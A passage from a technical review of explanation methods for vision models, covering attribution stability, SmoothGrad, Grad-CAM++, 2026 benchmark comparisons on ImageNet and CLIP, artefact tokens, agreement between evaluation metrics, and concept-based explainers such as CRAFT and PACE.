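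Such variation may arise because the models rely on different features, as in *The Attribution Impossibility*, rather than from a fault in the explanation method. Masking tests can check this. If each model's score falls faster when pixels are masked in the order given by its own map than in the order given by the other model's map, the maps describe a real difference between the models. If the two orders lower each model's score equally fast, the difference between the maps is probably noise from the method.

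Few people will retrain CLIP or DINOv2, but many train probes on their frozen features. Suppose one feature responds to a dog's head and another to its body, and in the training photographs both are 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else. Linear probes with weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) then give identical logits on those photographs, but their explanation maps mark the head, the body and both, respectively. Training can arrive at any of these weights, depending on the starting point.

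A small penalty on the sum of squared weights solves this problem. The three options have penalties of 4, 4 and 2, so training settles on (1, 1) wherever it starts. For a linear probe, such a penalty always leaves a single best set of weights, so one can no longer add the same vector to every class freely. Any variation that remains after full training comes from the choice of training images. One can measure it by training several probes on random subsets of the images and comparing their maps for photographs on which they agree.

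### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to make a map more stable is to average it over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does. The average of the gradients is the gradient of an averaged score:

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla F(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[F(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, which only approximates the gradient of the model itself. For example, the score F(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) has a fine ripple, so its slope swings between −4 and 6 over tiny distances. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, SmoothGrad gives a slope of almost exactly 1 everywhere. At x = 0 the true slope is 6, which accurately predicts the effect of increasing x by 0.001. If x increases by 0.2 instead, the score rises by about 0.15, and SmoothGrad's prediction of 0.2 is much closer than the plain gradient's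 1.2. Smoothing makes the explanation less faithful to very small changes but can make it more faithful to larger ones.

Crabbé and van der Schaar average explanations over transformations instead of noise. They compute maps for several flipped or shifted copies of an image, realign the maps and take the mean. They show that this makes any method more stable under those transformations. But if the model isn't exactly invariant, the result mixes explanations of slightly different predictions.

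Hu and colleagues build stability into the model. Their "faithful vision transformer", or FViT, must meet two conditions for every image x′ within a distance R of x:

$$V_k\big(w(x'),\,w(x)\big) \ge \beta, \qquad D\big(\bar y(x),\,\bar y(x')\big) \le \gamma$$

Here w is the model's vector of attention over the patches, $V_k$ is the share of the top k patches that two vectors have in common, and D measures the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities. To meet the conditions, Hu and colleagues add random noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones) and pass the result to an ordinary vision transformer. They prove that this works if the noise is strong enough.

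Both conditions concern stability, not whether the top patches influence the output. As the noise grows, the attention depends less on the original photograph, because the diffusion model has to generate more of the picture. The resulting map explains the whole system of noise, diffusion model and transformer. This is fine for someone who uses that system to make predictions, but it doesn't explain the original model.

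The method can also take a lot of computing time. One round of denoising takes about 0.32 seconds per image, which Hu and colleagues call fast, but they suggest repeating it many times. Their example of 100,000 rounds would take almost nine hours if run one after another. Their comparison with other methods deserves little weight, because it lists a different classification accuracy for each explanation method on the same model, rising in even steps of 0.01 across the five baselines. Computing an explanation after classification cannot change the classifier's accuracy.

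DAVE, a method by Wróbel and colleagues, does not change the model. It separates a vision transformer's gradient into parts and keeps the part that is stable and moves with the image, to suppress artefacts of the patch grid and of attention. The maps are cleaner, but the discarded part also belongs to the model's real gradient. If a model responds to where the patch boundaries fall, DAVE's maps will not show it.

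A last option is to train the model so that its maps move with the image. Jiao and colleagues compared two earlier methods of this kind, GC and CGC, with their own on ViT-B/16 and a 100-class version of ImageNet. Stability here is the overlap between the marked regions before and after a flip, with a penalty for very large regions:

| | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
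|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 0.936 | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| GC | 0.919 | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| CGC | 0.926 | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 0.933 | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |

The earlier methods, which train on gradient-based maps, lowered accuracy and insertion scores without making the marked regions more stable, and CGC made deletion much worse. Jiao and colleagues train instead on regions found by a greedy search that scores parts of the image by the model's output, so good insertion and deletion results are partly what they trained for. On the full ImageNet, their training also shrank the marked regions from 55% of the image to 31%. Because the stability score penalizes large regions, that alone could raise it. Their manuscript still contains notes about figures to be checked, which is another reason for caution. Since the training changes the weights,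 it can help someone building a new classifier, but not someone who needs to explain a model already in use.

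## Comparisons on pretrained models and real images

Most people who want to explain a vision model cannot retrain it or build images where the correct explanation is known, so they pick a method from a published comparison on ordinary images. Two such comparisons appeared in 2026, one covering only supervised classifiers trained on ImageNet labels and the other also covering CLIP. Most research on whether the tests agree also uses supervised classifiers. Apart from the CLIP results, the evidence below on foundation models comes from work on artefact tokens and image-text pairs.

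### Thirteen methods on eight classifiers

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a comparison of 13 attribution methods on 8 ImageNet classifiers. They tested all of them on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, which gives the exact outline of each object. ResNet-50 is convolutional, and the other seven models use attention in different ways. ViT-B/16 has ordinary global attention, while Swin-B restricts attention to small windows. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a formula whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

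These are some of the pointing-game scores, the share of images in which the map's peak falls inside the box around the object:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
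| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM does very well on the first three models but falls below the random score of 0.61 on EfficientViT-B2. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information so evenly over the final feature map that Grad-CAM's peak no longer lands on the object. In 20 images, the strength of the features varied less from place to place in EfficientViT than in Swin-B, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

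The correlation between the methods' rankings on two models measures how well the rankings transfer. Averaged over all pairs of models, it was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and random orders would average 0. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was only 0.17.

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, two of the eleven methods in these rankings, cause much of the disagreement. Without them, the average correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rises from 0.17 to 0.87. The other nine methods therefore rank in much the same order on these two very different models, at least for localisation. Someone using an unusual architecture has more reason to distrust Grad-CAM's ranking on ResNet-50 than SmoothGrad's.

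The cause of the differences is also uncertain. The models range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of size and architecture. Both linear-attention models belong to the same family, so the result may not apply to linear attention in general. The two methods made for attention, rollout and AttnLRP, ran only on ViT-B/16, because rollout needs a class token and AttnLRP has no rules for the other kinds of attention.

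### Pointing games with exact masks

The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, but the objects inside them cover only 18%, so the boxes contain more background than object. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of the whole map that falls on the object's exact outline:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{object}} M(p)}{\sum_p M(p)}$$

M(p) is the map's value at pixel p, without its sign. A uniform map scores 0.18 on average. They computed this score for six of the thirteen methods, all based on gradients or class activation maps:

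| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, while SmoothGrad averages them. VarGrad matches or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight models, although Grad-CAM looked nearly perfect on several of them in the pointing game. No method scores above 0.60 on any model.

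A low score here has several possible causes, including the resolution of the map. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM produces a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. A square object that fills 18% of a 224 × 224 image is about 95 pixels wide and usually touches 4 × 4 cells. A map that marked exactly those cells would score only 0.55 because they also include background. Grad-CAM's 0.51 on Swin-B is therefore close to the highest score such a coarse map can reach.

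The model may also use the background, and exact masks penalise a faithful map for marking it just as boxes do.

### A faithfulness score close to noise

Nishankar and colleagues measured faithfulness with faithfulness correlation, the masking test that hides random sets of pixels. The average scores all lay between −0.07 and 0.09. The researchers found no evidence that some methods consistently ranked above others across the eight models (Friedman test, p = 0.57).

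The settings made a clear result unlikely. Each run hid 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels (0.4%), or about one pixel per patch, and the neighbouring pixels show almost the same thing. Each image had only 20 runs, all from a single random seed. With 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, a correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√19 ≈ 0.23, so noise alone is enough to explain the standard deviations of about 0.22 to 0.25 in the scores of individual images.

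Nishankar and colleagues removed the signs from all maps before computing any measure, which may have further worsened some methods' results. For example, suppose hiding a patch raises the score by 2, and a map correctly gives that patch −2. Removing the sign changes the value to 2, which wrongly implies that hiding the patch lowers the score by 2.

The test behind this p-value treats each model as one observation and checks whether any methods rank high on most of them. If one method were more faithful on convolutional networks and another on transformers, the test could miss both differences. The result therefore shows only that faithfulness correlation, with these settings, gave no consistent ranking across the eight models. It could still be useful on some of them.

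The published numbers also look like averages over far fewer than 1,000 images. On five of the eight models, 53 of the 55 pointing scores for the methods that run on every model end in an even digit, such as 0.88 or 0.90. This would happen with 50 images, because each would count for 0.02, whereas with 1,000 images about half the scores should end in an odd digit. The faithfulness averages also fit a sample of 50. They spread around zero by about 0.03, as noise would with 50 images, while 1,000 images would give 0.007. If the averages do cover 1,000 images, the spread is too large to be noise and the score must carry some information after all.

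Grad-CAM's score of 0.55 is one of the two exceptions, and comparison with the exact masks confirms that it did badly on EfficientViT-B2. Small gaps between other methods are less certain, because a pointing score near 0.9 from 50 images has a standard error of about 0.04.

### Grad-CAM++ and a denominator near zero

Where Grad-CAM simply averages the gradient over a feature map, Grad-CAM++ first gives every position in the map its own weight:

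$$\alpha = \frac{f''}{2f'' + S f'''}$$

Here f″ and f‴ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to the activation at that position, and S is the sum of the feature map's activations. If f″ = 1 and S f‴ = −1.9, the weight is 10. If S f‴ is −1.99 instead, the weight is 100, and at −2.01 it is −100, so a tiny change in the image can flip the sign of a large weight.

Nishankar and colleagues propose that global attention makes a near-zero denominator more likely because every token affects the class score through the same softmax. The second term in the denominator therefore combines many contributions of different signs and can cancel the first. When attention is limited to small windows, fewer contributions interact and the denominator stays away from zero.

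They tested the two methods again on 100 images and reported the median max-sensitivity as well as the mean (lower is better):

| Model | Grad-CAM: median (mean) | Grad-CAM++: median (mean) | Images with no usable Grad-CAM++ map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 (0.32) | 0.19 (0.21) | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 (0.27) | 2.03 (18.1) | 12 |
| Swin-B | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.18 (0.20) | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.77 (1.53) | 78 |
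| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 (1.49) | 0.71 (276) | 16 |

On ViT-B/16, a single image with a value of 523 accounts for about a third of the mean. The median of 2.03 better represents a typical image and is still eight times that of Grad-CAM. On EfficientViT-B1, Grad-CAM++ is slightly more stable than Grad-CAM on a typical image, although its mean is 276. Grad-CAM++ usually produces no map on MaxViT-S, which also mixes tokens across the whole image.

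The pattern fits the proposed mechanism reasonably well, but nobody measured the denominators. Instead of computing second and third derivatives, common Grad-CAM++ software uses a shortcut from the original method, the square and cube of the gradient g. This reduces the weight to 1/(2 + gS), where S is the sum of a channel's activations. In ResNet-50, activations after a ReLU are never negative and the method uses only positive gradients, so the denominator is at least 2. In a transformer, S can be negative, so the denominator can reach zero. Negative activations may matter as much as global attention, though they don't explain why Swin-B stays stable.

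The choice of software also affects the results. Plain Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 had a mean of 1.94 in the main benchmark and 0.27 in the second test, which used different code. This sevenfold difference is nearly as large as the difference between the two methods' medians.

### ResNet-50, ViT and CLIP on photographs and medical scans

The other 2026 comparison includes a foundation model, CLIP. Kowsar and colleagues tested 11 attribution methods on CLIP, ResNet-50 and a supervised vision transformer. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small standardised images, and included only images that the model classified correctly.

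They ranked the methods by six measures and averaged the ranks. Four of the measures are insertion, deletion, infidelity and max-sensitivity. The others, PIC and AIC, restore a blurred image region by region in the order given by the map. PIC tracks the model's confidence relative to the original image, and AIC tracks whether the model gets the class right. With eleven methods, a random ranking would average 6. These are averages over the eleven datasets, calculated from the published ranks:

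| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4.58 | 6.94 | 6.00 |
| Gradient | 4.92 | 5.85 | 5.53 |
| Occlusion | 5.18 | 5.35 | 4.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.39 | 3.49 | 4.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 5.68 | 5.09 | 5.89 |

SmoothGrad ranks first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on the vision transformer and Occlusion on CLIP. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that gradients are less reliable on CLIP because it learned to match images with text rather than to separate classes. They did not test this separately.

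#### The score explained for CLIP

Kowsar and colleagues removed CLIP's text encoder and computed the maps through the image encoder alone. They do not specify the class score that replaced the image-text similarity. They may have used precomputed text vectors as a linear classifier or trained a probe, and these two scores can produce different maps. A user therefore can't judge from these results how well each method explains CLIP's similarity with a prompt.

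The medical-image results come from CLIP with small trained additions to its weights, so only the ImageNet results concern the original image encoder. Differences between CLIP's results and the supervised transformer's may partly reflect patch size. The paper describes both models as using 32-pixel patches, but its supplement names a supervised model with 16-pixel patches.

#### How much the ranks mean

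CLIP's results contain an accidental check on the benchmark. Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and CLIP has smooth activation functions instead, so the two methods should produce the same map. Their insertion, deletion and PIC scores are indeed identical on ImageNet and nine medical datasets, but their average ranks differ by 0.36. Occlusion leads Grad-CAM on CLIP by the same amount, so its first place is weak evidence that it is the better method. Grad-CAM's lead of 1.6 on the vision transformer is much more convincing.

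Infidelity adds most of this noise. On the breast ultrasound dataset, which has only 156 test images, the same CLIP map scored 0.175 under one name, the best of all eleven methods, and 0.246 under the other, which ranked eighth.

Kowsar and colleagues' use of infidelity is also a problem, because the measure depends on the scale of a map and they had already rescaled every map to lie between 0 and 1. In the four-patch toy model, this rescaling turns the Shapley values 2, 1, 0 and 3 into 0.67, 0.33, 0 and 1, and raises their infidelity for single patches from 0.5 to 3.1. The rescaled map still ranks the patches in the same order, but it no longer predicts how far the score will fall.

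PIC and AIC have the same values to three decimals in many rows, although they should measure different things, so one result counts twice in the average rank. On ImageNet with the vision transformer, Grad-CAM tied with Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies, both at 3.33. Counting the duplicate once changes their ranks to 3.8 and 3.6. In the paper's summary table, however, the same two methods have ranks of 2.17 and 5.17.

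The tied methods also differed in max-sensitivity, which was 0.40 for Grad-CAM and 0.15 for the other. An average rank doesn't show this difference, which would matter to a doctor working with noisy scans.

Occlusion has a max-sensitivity of exactly 0.000 on ResNet-50. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to its fixed sliding window, but Grad-CAM is also deterministic and scored 0.575. Adding noise to an image should change, at least slightly, how much the model's score falls when each patch is covered, so a software fault seems more likely. Occlusion also scored 0.000 for CLIP on the skin images, where it had its best result. Even if it had ranked last for stability there, it would still have had the best overall average.

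Occlusion is also slow. Nishankar and colleagues measured 11 seconds per image, compared with 27 milliseconds for Grad-CAM, though occlusion's time depends on how far the window moves at each step. Since its lead may be noise, occlusion is hardly worth the extra time for a large set of images.

### Artefact tokens in large transformers

Neither benchmark tested DINOv2, and both used transformers of about Base size, so they could have missed the problem that high-norm tokens cause in the attention maps of larger models. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* found that these tokens summarise the whole image.

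In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These tokens appeared in the middle layers, mostly at patches that look like their surroundings, such as sky or a plain wall, probably because the model loses little information by overwriting such patches. The paper found similar tokens in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and in DeiT-III, a supervised transformer, but not in the original DINO.

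For example, suppose the class token gives 30% of its attention to one patch of sky, 3% to each of ten dog patches and the remaining 40% to the other 185 patches. The attention map peaks in the sky, and each dog patch appears a tenth as bright. The map correctly shows which token the model read from, but it is misleading about the image because the information in that token may have come from the dog.

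Suppose the model has registers, and one of them receives the 30% instead. Software usually draws only the patch tokens, so the dog becomes the brightest part of the map. The new map looks much better, but it omits the same 30% of attention that the old map showed in the wrong place. Registers make attention maps more plausible, but it takes a separate test to find out whether the maps are also more faithful.

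One such test is to drop the sky patch before the first layer. If the class score hardly changes, the sky itself was not important, even though its token received much attention. The model may store the summary at another plain patch. Changing the token after the middle layers instead tests whether the model needs the stored summary.

Retraining a foundation model with registers takes more compute than most users have. In 2025, Jiang and co-authors proposed a method that avoids retraining. They found that a small number of neurons produce the high-norm tokens in models such as CLIP and DINOv2, and moved those neurons' activations to an extra, untrained token. This gave cleaner attention maps, and they also applied it to vision-language models. The method alters the model's computation, so users should check that the score being explained stays about the same.

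### Explaining image-text pairs

An ordinary attribution map of CLIP's similarity score can't show which part of the image matches which word. Suppose the text is "a dog and a cat", and the score rises by 2 when the dog and the word "dog" are both present, and by another 2 when the cat and the word "cat" are both present. Each animal and each word then has a Shapley value of 1. A faulty model that matched the dog with "cat" and the cat with "dog" would produce the same values.

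In 2025, Baniecki and co-authors introduced FIxLIP, a method that gives values to pairs, such as one image patch and one word, as well as to individual patches and words. If an image shows a dog and a cat, a correct model would get positive values for pairing the dog with "dog" and the cat with "cat", while a model that confuses the two would get them for pairing the dog with "cat" and the cat with "dog". To test FIxLIP, they extended the pointing game and the insertion and deletion curves from single patches to pairs. On photographs from COCO and ImageNet, explanations with pairs did better than ordinary maps, which score patches individually.

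This is direct evidence about foundation models, since they compared CLIP and SigLIP 2 using the similarity score itself. But they designed both the method and the extended tests, so an independent comparison would be useful. Pairs are also harder to read, because an image of 196 patches and a text of eight words have 1,568 patch-word pairs, and a person can look at only a few of them.

### Whether the tests agree with one another

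Since two masking scores can rank the same maps in opposite orders, a benchmark's winner may depend on which score its designers chose. Klein and co-authors examined this problem in LATEC, a 2024 benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 measures that covers images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with 7,560 combinations in all. They found that conflicts between measures often make rankings unreliable, and recommended considering both a method's average rank and how much its rank varies across measures. Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, did particularly well, though earlier comparisons had left it out.

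#### Fourteen measures on a vision transformer

In *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers*, Stassin, Corduant and colleagues (2023) examined whether measures of the same property agree. They applied 14 measures to more than a dozen attribution methods on a supervised ViT-B/16, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Six of the measures concern faithfulness, three stability, three the simplicity of the attribution map, and two randomisation.

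They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of methods that two measures put in the same order and those they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{same order} - \text{opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For example, if one measure ranks three methods A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, the measures agree on the order of two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is 1/3.

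Only average sensitivity and max-sensitivity gave similar rankings, which is unsurprising because they are the average and maximum of the same kind of distance. The six faithfulness measures gave different rankings, but all of them gave low scores to a random map, so they may be better at detecting a very bad map than at ranking good ones.

One method ranked second-best on two of the stability measures but second-worst on the third, the local Lipschitz estimate. This is surprising because the estimate mainly divides the change in the map by the size of the noise. In an image with 150,528 values, random noise has almost the same size every time, so the division should hardly affect the ranking. The software's settings, such as the amount of noise, may therefore have influenced the results as much as the measures' definitions did.

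Some of the disagreement between faithfulness measures may come from scoring one of them backwards. Stassin and colleagues describe two measures, pixel flipping and selectivity, that both remove the highest-ranked parts first and compute the area under the curve. A low area should be good for both, but they treat a high area as good for pixel flipping. This reversal would make measures that agree appear to disagree. It would not produce the near-zero correlations they report for most pairs of measures, so their main finding probably holds.

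Their choice of score may also have added noise. They explained the labelled class of each photograph, but the model predicted that class for only 72% of them, so the remaining maps explain a class that the model did not choose. Their results still match one finding of Nishankar and colleagues. The average faithfulness correlations of all the real methods were within 0.03 of one another.

#### Agreement between images

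Even a single measure may rank methods differently from one photograph to the next. Tomsett and co-authors proposed measuring this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether several raters agree. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, use the same approach. Each image acts as a rater and ranks the methods by their faithfulness scores on that image. Then

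$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if all images give the same ranking and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

Suppose three methods, A, B and C, are ranked on each of three images, and alpha is computed with squared differences in rank as the measure of disagreement. If the order is A, B, C on two images and A, C, B on the third, alpha is 0.70. If the order on the third image is C, B, A instead, alpha is −0.19.

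Tomsett and co-authors found that rankings were very inconsistent between images. This is bad news for someone who wants to know which method to trust for one particular photograph. It is less serious for a benchmark, because averaging over many images removes much of the variation. With many images, alpha is close to the average correlation between two images' rankings. If that correlation is 0.1, the average rankings from two separate sets of 100 images should have a correlation of about

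$$\frac{100 \times 0.1}{1 + 99 \times 0.1} = 0.92$$

The average can therefore be reliable even when alpha is low. A low alpha may even reflect real differences between images, since one method could be more faithful on photographs with a single object and another on crowded scenes.

Gomez and Mouchère tried to raise alpha by adding masked images and deliberately misleading ones to the classifier's training data, and by using a loss that puts less weight on images the model already classifies confidently. On ResNet-50 networks trained on birds, cars, aircraft and two kinds of medical images, these changes could make rankings more consistent, though the effect depended on the measure, the dataset and the methods compared.

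Their result supports the concern that unfamiliar masked images disturb faithfulness scores. But as with ROAR, the new training produces a different model, so the approach has limited use for a frozen foundation model.

#### Testing the tests

MetaQuantus, which Hedström and co-authors published in 2023, evaluates a measure without comparing it with other measures. Its reliability score was used earlier to compare versions of the weight randomisation test. It checks how much a measure's scores change when the images or the model are disturbed, whether slight disturbances leave the ranking of explanation methods unchanged, and whether severe ones make the scores worse.

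MetaQuantus can identify measures that are too noisy to use, such as a faithfulness correlation based on 20 runs, but it can't establish that a measure captures the right property. For example, someone could define "faithfulness" as the share of an explanation map that falls on the object. Slight noise would hardly change this share, and severe disturbance would scatter the map and lower the share. The measure could therefore score well in MetaQuantus even if the model relied entirely on a caption outside the object.

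## Explanations that use concepts

An attribution map shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but not what it detected there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard et al., 2022) gives the example of a ResNet-50 that classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The paper's concept-based explanation traced the mistake to two patterns, dirt and ski pants, which are common in photographs of people shovelling. Testing such an explanation requires checking separately that these patterns are present in the model's activations and that the output depends on them.

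### How to find concepts

Most methods start from a large table of activations A, with one row per patch token or image crop and one column per feature. They approximate it as a product of two smaller tables. The dictionary D has one row for each concept's direction, and Z records how much of each concept every token contains. As Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, explain, several well-known methods minimise the same error,

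$$\min_{Z,D} \|A - ZD\|^2$$

and differ mainly in their constraints:

| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| K-means | Each token belongs to exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis | Concept directions are perpendicular |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (CRAFT) | Neither Z nor D contains negative numbers |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes Z, and only a few concepts are active per token |

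CRAFT explains one class at a time:

1. Collect the images that the model assigns to the class, including its mistakes.
2. Cut crops from them, resize the crops and record their activations at a chosen layer.
3. Factorise the activations into concepts.
4. For a new image, find the non-negative amounts of these concepts that best reproduce its activation.

CRAFT splits a concept that is hard to understand into simpler ones by taking the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. Using crops avoids filling removed parts of an image with an artificial colour. The factorisation requires non-negative activations, such as those after a ReLU. Patch tokens contain negative values, so for vision transformers researchers use variants that allow negative values in D.

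A sparse autoencoder handles negative values without modification. The common TopK version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

where x is a token, TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat{x}$ close to x. Because it works in small batches, it can use all 250 million patch tokens that DINOv2 produces for ImageNet.

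Mixture models, such as PACE below, treat the tokens as clusters and give each token a probability of belonging to each one.

### Reconstruction and use

Concepts can reconstruct a model's activations well even if they don't matter to its output. Suppose an activation has two features that vary independently, the first being 10 or −10 and the second 1 or −1. A single concept that captures the first feature explains 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance in the activation. If the model's score depends only on the second feature, this concept explains none of the variation in the score.

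The concepts' contributions to a linear score $w\cdot h$, such as a probe's logit, leave a remainder of $w\cdot\varepsilon$ unexplained, where ε is the reconstruction error. This remainder deserves attention with DINOv2 because, when Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained one of their autoencoders on that model, the reconstruction error was highest for the class token, which many probes read.

The effect of removing a concept also depends on the layer. If a classifier reads only the class token, removing concepts from the final patch tokens cannot change its prediction, however well those concepts describe the image.

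If the rest of the model is not linear, the direct test is to change the concept amounts and run the remaining layers. CRAFT measures the effect with total Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis:

$$S_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(F \mid \text{all concepts except } k)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

This is the share of the output's variation that remains, on average, when every other concept is held fixed. Suppose the four parts of the toy model are concepts, each present half the time, with f = 3C + H + 2HB as before. The indices are then 0.60 for the caption, 0.33 for the head, 0.13 for the body and 0 for the grass. They add up to slightly more than 1 because the indices for the head and the body both include the interaction between them.

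Fel, Picard and colleagues prefer Sobol indices to the concept gradients used in an earlier method, because gradients in deep networks are noisy. Deletion and insertion tests also work with concepts instead of pixels. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), Sobol indices gave better estimates of concept importance on both tests, over more than 100,000 images. This supports the ranking of CRAFT's concepts on convolutional networks, but it does not show that the factorisation found everything the network used.

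### PACE's requirements and model

Wang, Tan and Wang (2024), in *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, developed PACE for vision transformers. They set out five requirements for a concept-based explanation, where θ is the list of an image's K concept scores:

- **Faithfulness:** θ should be enough to recover the model's predicted label. They fit a logistic regression from θ to that label on training images and report its accuracy on test images.
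- **Stability:** θ should change little when the image is augmented. They measure ‖θ − θ′‖/‖θ‖, where θ′ belongs to the augmented copy, so lower is better.
- **Sparsity:** most of an image's concept scores should be close to zero, meaning below a tenth of the average score.
- **Multi-level structure:** there should be explanations for the whole dataset, for each image and for each patch.
- **Parsimony:** the total number of concepts should be small.

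PACE is a generative model, a hypothetical recipe for producing the tokens and predictions that one actually observes. It resembles a topic model, which treats a document as a mixture of topics. For each image, the recipe is:

1. Draw θ, a set of K proportions that add up to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. For each patch, draw one concept with probabilities θ.
3. Draw the patch token from that concept's Gaussian distribution, which has its own mean and covariance.
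4. Draw the predicted label from a softmax over the classes, based on the share of patches assigned to each concept.
5. For the image and an augmented copy, draw a yes-or-no variable for whether they come from the same original.

Patches count in proportion to the attention they get from the class token in the last layer. With 197 tokens per image, a patch that receives 20% of the attention counts as about 39 patches. This could cause trouble in large models with artefact tokens. The patch of sky in the earlier example, which received 30% of the attention, would count as 59 patches.

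Fitting PACE means working backwards from the observed tokens and labels to the concepts. Let φ̄ be an image's average concept probabilities over its patches, and φ̄′ those of its augmented copy. PACE maximises the sum of three terms, $L = L_e + L_f + L_s$. The first, $L_e$, rewards concepts whose Gaussians fit the tokens, and keeps θ close to its Dirichlet distribution. The other two are approximately

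$$L_f = \eta_{\hat y}\cdot\bar\phi - \log\sum_n e^{\eta_n\cdot\bar\phi}, \qquad L_s = \beta\cdot(\bar\phi\circ\bar\phi') - \log\sum_{i\ne m} e^{\beta\cdot(\bar\phi\circ\bar\phi_i)}$$

Here $\eta_n$ holds the learned weights for class n, $\hat y$ is the predicted class, β is a learned vector, ∘ multiplies element by element, and the last sum runs over all images except m, the image being explained. $L_f$ rewards concepts that predict the label. $L_s$ rewards concepts that are similar for an image and its augmented copy but different for other images.

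Wang and colleagues also prove that L is at most a constant plus the sum of three mutual informations: between the tokens and the explanation, between the label and the concepts, and between the concepts of the original and augmented images. A high L therefore guarantees that the sum is not too low, but this upper bound does not establish their conclusion that maximising L is equivalent to maximising the sum.

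### PACE's results

The synthetic Color dataset has 2,000 images in two classes. One class contains red and yellow areas, the other green and blue, all on black. Each image starts as 2 × 2 pixels, which are enlarged with gradual colour transitions and some noise. The three real datasets contain 102 kinds of flower (Flower), 196 car models (Cars) and 200 bird species (CUB). The model is ViT-Base. These are the results for PACE, the plain gradient and CRAFT:

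| | Color | Flower | Cars | CUB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: PACE | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Faithfulness: gradient | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Faithfulness: CRAFT | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Stability: PACE | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Stability: gradient | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Stability: CRAFT | 4.49 | 0.52 | 1.76 | 0.64 | 1.85 |

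PACE has the best average on both measures among six methods. Its lead over the gradient in faithfulness comes mostly from Flower, and the two methods tie on Color and Cars.

CRAFT's near-zero scores reveal little about the method. It learns separate concepts for each class, so its fifth concept may be a petal for one flower and a leaf for another. A single logistic regression over all classes can't use these concept values meaningfully. CRAFT also assumes non-negative activations, but a vision transformer's activations can be negative.

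#### Predicting the label is not using the concept

A logistic regression can predict a label from any information correlated with it. PACE's three main concepts for the black-footed albatross are ocean, brown feathers and long wings, which Wang and colleagues call crucial for the classification. But if most albatrosses in the dataset appear over the sea, the ocean concept will predict the label even if the model does not use the sea. Removing the concept from the activations and running the rest of the model would directly test whether the model uses it.

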